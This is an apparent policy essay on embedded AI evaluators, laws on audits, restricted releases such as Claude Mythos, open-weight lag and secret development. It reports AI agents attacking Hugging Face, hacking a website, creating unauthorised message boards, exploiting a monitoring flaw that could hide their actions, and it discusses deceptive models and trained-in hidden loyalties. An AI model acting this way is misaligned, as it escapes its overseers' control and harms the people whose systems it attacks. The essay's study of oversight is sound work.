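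Other evaluators get less access than METR. Those in a middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

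On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine four claims, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

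- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each of these is specific enough that Apollo could find it false, and together they make up much of a safety case. But Apollo's terms are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI approves a list of staff who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses. Nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety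 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may be true, but Altman promised employee-like access in September, and an employee who couldn't talk freely to colleagues or read their messages would struggle to do most jobs. The four studies OpenAI has commissioned are serious, but they fall short of what he promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also points out that OpenAI described METR's work as "less expansive" than METR's published proposal for such assessments.

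A separate dispute could affect how freely OpenAI's staff talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, approved interviews will be less useful.

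### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

The most familiar worry is that evaluators will go easy on whoever pays them, and Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would clearly not meet that standard, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

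METR doesn't take payment for such assessments, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the July attack. Even an unpaid evaluator needs developers to invite it back, because it has no legal right of entry. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's Risk Report in May, and Anthropic gave it desks and laptops five months later, which suggests that a critical evaluator can be invited back.

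A regulator could do more by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. Developers would still be paying, but they couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. New York already makes developers pay towards the cost of its disclosure system.

There are also very few people who can do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the amount an employee reads, and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

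AI can help with the reading. Wijk and colleagues used it to produce well over a thousand pages of analysis, and say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without it. But the AI made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Training more people is a better long-term answer, but it will take years. OpenAI has proposed that the government give grants to new assessment organisations.

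After the monitoring review, OpenAI received 61 pages of results and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't say independently what OpenAI had redacted, though they expect to be able to in future work. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of unpatched holes in a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. But the facts a company most wants to keep from rivals, such as how it trained a model, are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

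A sensible compromise would be for the evaluator to send the full report to a government body and publish a shorter one explaining what was left out and how much it matters. The evaluators' newer agreements allow this kind of public report. Apollo, for example, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator who moves between companies could carry algorithmic secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed assigning employees to watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI took similar precautions in its monitoring review. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

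Keeping devices on the premises is a small burden for evaluators. The other measures have bigger drawbacks, because people speak less freely in front of a minder, and barring evaluators from working for two developers would worsen the shortage of qualified ones. The added risk also seems small, since thousands of employees already know some of these secrets and any of them can take a job with a competitor.

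### Duties in law and duties on paper

Most of these arrangements exist because a company agreed to them, but Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement. An auditor's findings may embarrass a company or give the state a reason to act, but the auditor can't order the company to withdraw a model.

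Two Californian bills deal with the evaluators themselves. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have the state approve private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers who volunteer. An early version gave certified developers some protection if people later sued them for harm, which would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct, but it wouldn't require developers to hire them.

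The only federal measure in place is the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November agreements, so it may have had some effect. The other schemes are proposals. In its June blueprint, OpenAI suggested yearly audits, periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies, and, once CAISI has enough staff, a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in the autumn.

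| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Whom the evaluator must tell | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company chooses; funding is unsettled | Unsettled | The company |
| OpenAI's blueprint, yearly audit | The developer | Unsettled | The developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint, technical assessment | Must be a CAISI-certified body; payment is unsettled | CAISI | The developer |
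| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, from evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Commerce, within 72 hours, if it finds an imminent risk of a listed kind | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |

OpenAI's plan would give the government information but no veto. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response but could still release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. A government that wanted to weaken the system could do so quietly by underfunding CAISI.

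The main rival to these drafts is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It also requires developers to use outside evaluators, but those evaluators would need a licence and have to meet set standards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, expects such evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators, so if he is right, only Congress could fix the problem.

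### Whether Anthropic's draft weakens existing powers

According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in June that a government agency be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The October draft is much more cautious. Commerce could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe, which the draft defines much as California's SB 53 does. Commerce would have to make its own case in court, and the judge would not defer to it or to the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

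The most heated argument is about the powers the draft would take away. It would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws on frontier AI, such as those of California, New York and Illinois. It would go further than that act by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that court orders restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than they are now, and Hashim agrees.

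Hashim does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He also describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. A company in that position has reason to want a judge between itself and an official who might block its models for political reasons, and the public has some reason to want that too. This fear justifies requiring a court order, but not telling the court to weigh only the drawbacks of acting, or preventing state courts, which the president doesn't control, from acting at all.

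Whether the draft would weaken oversight overall depends on how effective the existing powers are. They are general powers not designed for AI, and a state judge might well refuse to use them against a frontier model. Commerce's new power would at least be explicit. But a weak power held by many bodies can be more useful than a slightly stronger one held by a single department, especially if that department doesn't want to use it.

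Anthropic has made some concessions. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state powers was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five elements that he thinks federal law should contain. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as opposing any broad override of state law.

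The July attack shows how narrow the October wording is. Suppose an embedded evaluator had learned in June that OpenAI's research model was setting up unauthorised message boards. The evaluator would have had to tell Commerce only if this amounted to an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, which few people would have believed at the time. Even after the attack, Commerce would have struggled to get an order. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth in six to twelve months. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that damage on that scale was foreseeable and near-term, while OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that nobody had been hurt.

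## Restricting who can use a finished model

An outside evaluator may find that a model would be dangerous in some people's hands and very useful in others'. The developer can then offer controlled access, which lets only vetted users run the model, instead of releasing or shelving it.

A company could keep a model entirely for its own staff, or it could publish the weights and let anyone use the model for anything. An ordinary commercial chatbot falls between these extremes, because anyone with a credit card can use it but the company can refuse requests and close accounts. Controlled access is stricter, since the company checks each user before they start.

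### How controlled access works

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to use a model to look for security holes in the hospital's network. When the team applies for access, the developer checks that its members work for the hospital and have a good reason to ask. If approved, they send requests over the internet to the model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The developer logs the requests, and automatic filters block some of them. If the team starts probing a bank's network instead, the developer can close the team's account the same day.

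These restrictions all depend on where the model runs. If the hospital had the weights, it could switch off the logging, train the model to stop refusing requests, and give copies to others.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the approach and set out a theory of it. He divided the controls into two types. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what, either through the software, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests, or through procedure, such as by denying an account to anyone who wants medical diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls.

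Shevlane's main argument is that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Researchers had mostly debated which information to publish. Publishing only some of it works for facts, since a country can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret. It works badly for know-how, because anyone who knows enough to do the good things usually knows enough to do the bad ones. For example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Letting people use a model without releasing the information avoids this problem and lets the developer change its mind later.

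His early example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet, partly for safety and partly to make money. These motives are still hard to separate. Keeping a model's weights private also helps a company keep its customers, so its safety reasons deserve some scrutiny even when they are good.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) ask how much of the benefit of open release a developer could provide in other ways. The benefits they consider are outside scrutiny of the model, faster progress in useful research, and less concentration of control over AI in a few companies. Their alternatives include special access for researchers and auditors, release in stages, and democratic oversight of developers. They acknowledge that each has shortcomings but think the alternatives can achieve many of the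 same goals at less risk.

Whether they are right depends largely on whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Openness has tended to help defenders of ordinary software, because many people find bugs and share the fixes. Seger and colleagues expected highly capable AI to be different, because users can remove a model's safeguards, researchers often struggle to fix its flaws, and nobody can make criminals install a safer version. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", though better defences might make them safe to open later. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached that point.

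### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use). Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic said it wanted these defenders to fix their software before less careful developers had similar models.

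Other restricted releases followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted partners |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspended on the US government's orders; some US organisations later regained Mythos |
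| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The same split as in June |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Strongest cyber functions for a small group only |
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at first |
| 6 October | Anthropic's strongest models | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

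*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, a week later, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. When a member of the public asks Fable 5 something sensitive, the system may pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the trade publication VKTR. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for vetted users and planned to do so field by field. A biologist would get help with biology and chemistry but would still face the blocks on hacking.

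This arrangement gives the public most of what the model can do. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the model scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and attributed such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But the same page also reports that Opus 5.5, a model outside the restricted Mythos line, scored 67.6% on a hacking test when Anthropic turned its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Keeping the Mythos models from the public is therefore no longer enough unless the safeguards on ordinary models also work.

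Outsiders cannot easily tell how ready those safeguards were. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for general release. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and said its new safeguards were sufficient. The work may have been almost finished by 2 June, but outsiders had little time to check.

OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

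### What defenders did with early access

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

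Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in these numbers looking impressive, but it had outside firms check some of them. In a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were about as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. There is also some evidence from outside the company. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared.

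Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Across flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 confirmed patches out of 1,596 reports, or about 6%. These figures are early and miss some unannounced fixes. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

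Suppose, generously, that maintainers made all 75 patches in the 45 days after the April announcement. That is about 1.7 a day. To patch 3,900 flaws in four months, they would need

3,900 / 120 ≈ 33 a day,

or about 20 times that pace. Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's bug-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Early access to the strongest model may therefore matter less than having someone whose job is to install the fixes.

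### Unauthorised users on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the programme and were still using the model two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that helps train AI.

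Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. The source was apparently close to the group and might have said this even if it were false, but supported the account of the access itself with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

The leak weakens the case for controlled access, but less than it may seem to. These people could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle find them and shut them out, which it could not have done if they had downloaded the weights. Worryingly, they seem to have gone unnoticed for two weeks. Logging helps only if someone reads the logs and knows which users should be there. Every extra partner and supplier also gives outsiders another way in, so expanding the programme makes it harder to secure, even as it becomes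 more useful.

### How much time a restriction buys

Even if a restricted model never leaks, the restriction works only temporarily, because developers of open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025.

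For hacking, the gap seems to be a bit longer. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, about seven months older, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

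If open-weight developers matched Mythos Preview after four months, defenders had until about 7 August. If it took them seven, the date was 7 November. What defenders can do by then depends on each step between finding a flaw and protecting users from it. Suppose a company takes 30 days to scan its software and 15 to check and report what it finds. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and the industry normally allows users about 45 days to install a patch before the details come out. The total is

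30 + 15 + 14 + 45 = 104 days,

which just fits into four months. But under the same industry convention, a finder waits up to 90 days for a patch before publishing. A maintainer who took all of that time would bring the total to

30 + 15 + 90 + 45 = 180 days,

two months too late in the first case and a month early in the second. Whether a restriction protects people can therefore depend on a few months' difference in the lag, and nobody knows the lag that precisely.

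*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months could be nearly eight. But yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. He also warns that matching an older model doesn't show how far ahead the current best one is. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

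An average can also mislead when progress comes in jumps. AISI called the advances of April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some of the largest it had seen, and said it could not predict from its estimate how quickly open-weight models would match them. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of 16 October, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. That puts it level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, so it was probably close to Mythos Preview but may not have caught up.

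Restricting access might also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, and they can't easily do this with a model they can't use. It is unclear how much of the catching up depends on distillation, and the public releases of Fable presumably reduced this advantage.

Attackers don't have to wait for a perfect match, though. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could take fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users and turn them into working attacks. It did so for six versions of the browser at roughly $1,000 each. A patch can therefore show attackers where a flaw is while most people are still exposed to it. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested Mythos on a Windows flaw that was already public, the model wrote an attack in 31 minutes.

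So defenders should probably spend much of the time they gain on delivering updates faster, because finding more bugs than anyone can fix doesn't help much. Anthropic gives similar advice and also recommends basic precautions that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Developers can use the same months to build and test safeguards, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable.

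### Who gets protected first

Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos to repair their software before everyone else. Its first partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it sells its models through all three companies' cloud services. The policy institute IAPS described the programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. A smaller competitor of one of these companies could reasonably feel that Anthropic had given its rival a head start.

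Anthropic can reply that a repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who uses them. This is a good reason to start with the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, but a weaker reason to start with JPMorganChase, because a bank that fixes its own systems mainly protects its own customers.

Shevlane suggested that bodies other than the developer could decide on access, or that governments could regulate it. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent organisation might be the ideal home for this kind of work. But governments have their own priorities. Red Hot Cyber reports that after the US government issued its directive in June, the people defending critical infrastructure lost a tool they had been using to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. Partners in other countries, who had no say in the decision,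 presumably had to wait longer.

Vetting tends to favour large organisations, even when nobody intends it. A big bank has staff who can fill in the application and meet the security requirements, but a rural clinic probably doesn't. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 in its programme by June were at most 0.1% of that number.

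In August, Anthropic tried to reach more of them by providing the model's results instead of access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Providing results seems the best answer to the worry about small organisations, since the clinic could get the protection through a product it already uses. It doesn't help much with unusual problems, where a security expert needs to question the model directly.

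Independent researchers complain instead that they can study a restricted model only if its owner agrees. A developer could reject a critic's application or leave it unanswered for months. The evaluators who now work inside some companies also had to negotiate their terms. Shevlane proposed letting academics run tests remotely on a private model's inner workings, but AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs the weights themselves.

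Researchers can do a lot of this work on open-weight models that are a few months behind. If they find that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, the finding may well apply to closed models too. But they can't determine whether Mythos itself is deceptive without access to it, and someone other than the developer would need the power to grant that access.

### The dispute over open weights

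Supporters of open weights think controlled access solves the wrong problem. They worry more that a few companies will decide who can use the most powerful technology in the world, and the events of June show that a government can make the decision for those companies. Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. AISI is worried about misuse, but it also lists advantages of open-weight models. Users can run them privately, adapt them to their own needs, and rely on them not to change.

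Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get nearly as far, but both a school with no security budget and a criminal can afford to run it many times.

The supporters' best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital can't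 change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Papadatos seems to be right about timing, at least for hacking. The slow patching of open-source software suggests that if everyone suddenly got Mythos's abilities, many defenders couldn't use them as fast as attackers could. Delangue's example shows that a skilled technology company can defend itself with an open-weight model, but most organisations lack that skill. The argument applies only to dangerous abilities, so it gives no reason to withhold a model that is good at translation or chemistry homework. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done far more good than harm up to 2023.

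Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that is unsure can wait six months and release them later. Some people would lose the model's benefits for that time, and the developer could keep finding reasons to wait. It could reduce suspicion that it was doing so by stating in advance what would have to happen before it released the weights, such as most users having installed the patches for the serious flaws its model had found.

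None of this binds a developer that wants to publish straight away. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of new models covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones so far. If that is still the case, the framework leaves out open-weight models even though they, unlike closed models, cannot be withdrawn after a mistake.

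## The argument against developing powerful AI in secret

Controlled access restricts a developer's customers but does little about its own staff, who may use a model for months before any customer applies for it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an internal research model, so rules about releases would not have covered them.

Internal use matters most when a model helps to build its successor. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. In between, thousands of copies write training code, run experiments and sort the data for the next model. If training gave the model an unintended aim, it has had six months of access to the work that will shape its successor. Good safeguards in July would protect the public from misuse but wouldn't undo any influence the model had already had on that work.

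Outsiders know little about what companies check before this work begins. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire asks developers about internal deployment, but four of the nine companies in its summer 2026 index didn't answer it, and the other five reported on their own practices. OpenAI has admitted that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Acknowledges ‘Wiki Incident’ and Need for More Transparency*.

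According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that goes beyond the current frontier before letting it help develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also wants risk assessments to be mandatory before companies use advanced models internally. A waiting period is only as useful as the testing done during it, and two weeks is a short time to study a model that may behave deceptively.

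### Self-reported figures on AI research

Nearly all the figures on how much AI research is now done by AI come from the companies developing it. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. OpenAI also supplied the figures on how much its research staff use agents and how often those agents succeed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*.

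None of these figures shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes

0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68

of its original time, so research goes about one and a half times as fast, not five. The rest of the project (choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish, deciding what they mean) becomes the bottleneck. This is partly why observers disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is the start of a feedback loop or just better tools, a disagreement that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes. OpenAI leans towards the feedback loop. In its *blueprint for a federal framework*, the company said it already saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

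### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the transparency proposal with Ball, made his fullest case against secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

1. There is a good chance that a company will build AGI before 2030.
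2. The company could keep it secret for some months. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a new capability's first appearance inside a company and its announcement.
3. The company's leaders will want to keep it secret, because they fear public anger, faster rivals and anyone who could shut them down. Meanwhile they will use it to build stronger systems.
4. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the systems are safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which warnings to act on.
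5. Hurried, largely automated development will produce at least a few systems that try to stop people from noticing their faults, and so small a group will probably miss some.
6. If the group does manage to give the systems the aims it wants, they will serve that group.

He concludes from points 1 to 5 that the most likely result is superhuman AI with the wrong aims, run by people who think its aims are right. If he is wrong about that, he concludes from points 1 to 4 and 6, a few people will have unprecedented power. They could use it to take over the government, or merely to avoid being tried for risks they took earlier.

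Optimism about alignment therefore doesn't answer the argument, since the better the company controls its systems, the more power its leaders have. Kokotajlo's reasoning deserves more attention than his rough odds for different kinds of misalignment, which add up to 95% and use labels missing from his own list of types.

### Whether the premises hold

The date is the part of the argument that is easiest to doubt and matters least. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that AI will be doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Someone who thinks 2040 is more likely can still accept the rest of the argument, and has more time to act. The July attack also showed that a model well short of AGI can do serious harm before anyone outside has heard of it.

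Companies can keep secrets for a while. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board. The public found out on 4 September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A company that can keep quiet about an incident on somebody else's website can presumably keep quiet about what a model does on its own machines. Kokotajlo allows one exception: AGI might have to learn from millions of customers as it goes, and a company couldn't hide that.

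His prediction about motives has been less accurate so far. He expected leaders to conceal that they were automating research, but OpenAI announced its target dates and Anthropic publishes how much code Claude writes. Both companies want investors and recruits, so they have reasons to boast. They are less keen to publish failures. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The incentives could also change. A company gains from advertising a useful coding agent when two competitors also have one, but it may not gain from revealing that it alone has AGI.

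More people can check now than in 2025, because METR and others work inside some developers. But the government's role looks a lot like what Kokotajlo predicted. In June, President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which companies give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026).

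Kokotajlo was less accurate about how AI companies and the government would get along. He thought a company would bring the president in as a sort of fellow conspirator, so that the president would treat any whistleblower as a traitor. Instead, the government shut down Anthropic's best models for 19 days in June.

Would more reviewers find more faults? Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing a particular hidden fault. With 30 reviewers working independently, the chance that at least one notices is

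1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%,

and with 300 it is over 99%. This is the case for letting more people look, but it depends heavily on the word "independently". If all 300 read the same summary and the company left the evidence out of it, none of them will notice anything. The people inside may have a similar problem. Kokotajlo told the Senate that once AI does the research, staff will rely on explanations written by AI to understand what is happening. METR's investigators, who used AI to read the transcripts of the July attack, took some time to catch its mistakes.

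Finding a fault also doesn't fix it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a redesign that would probably let people read a system's high-level thoughts, but would be expensive and make the system less powerful. He concedes that even with full publicity, the same few people would decide whether to adopt it, though they would have to decide while many others argued with them.

### Hidden loyalties

If a controllable system will serve whoever controls it, the danger is greater when most of the company's own staff don't know whom it serves. This could happen through a hidden loyalty, which is an aim, deliberately trained into a model, to serve some person or group without its users knowing. The model might answer millions of ordinary questions honestly and act on the loyalty only when it matters, for example while advising a government on whom to appoint.

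Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who try to seize power illegally have usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI does more of these people's work, plotters need fewer people to cooperate. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on while helping to train its successors, so whoever planted it might benefit for years.

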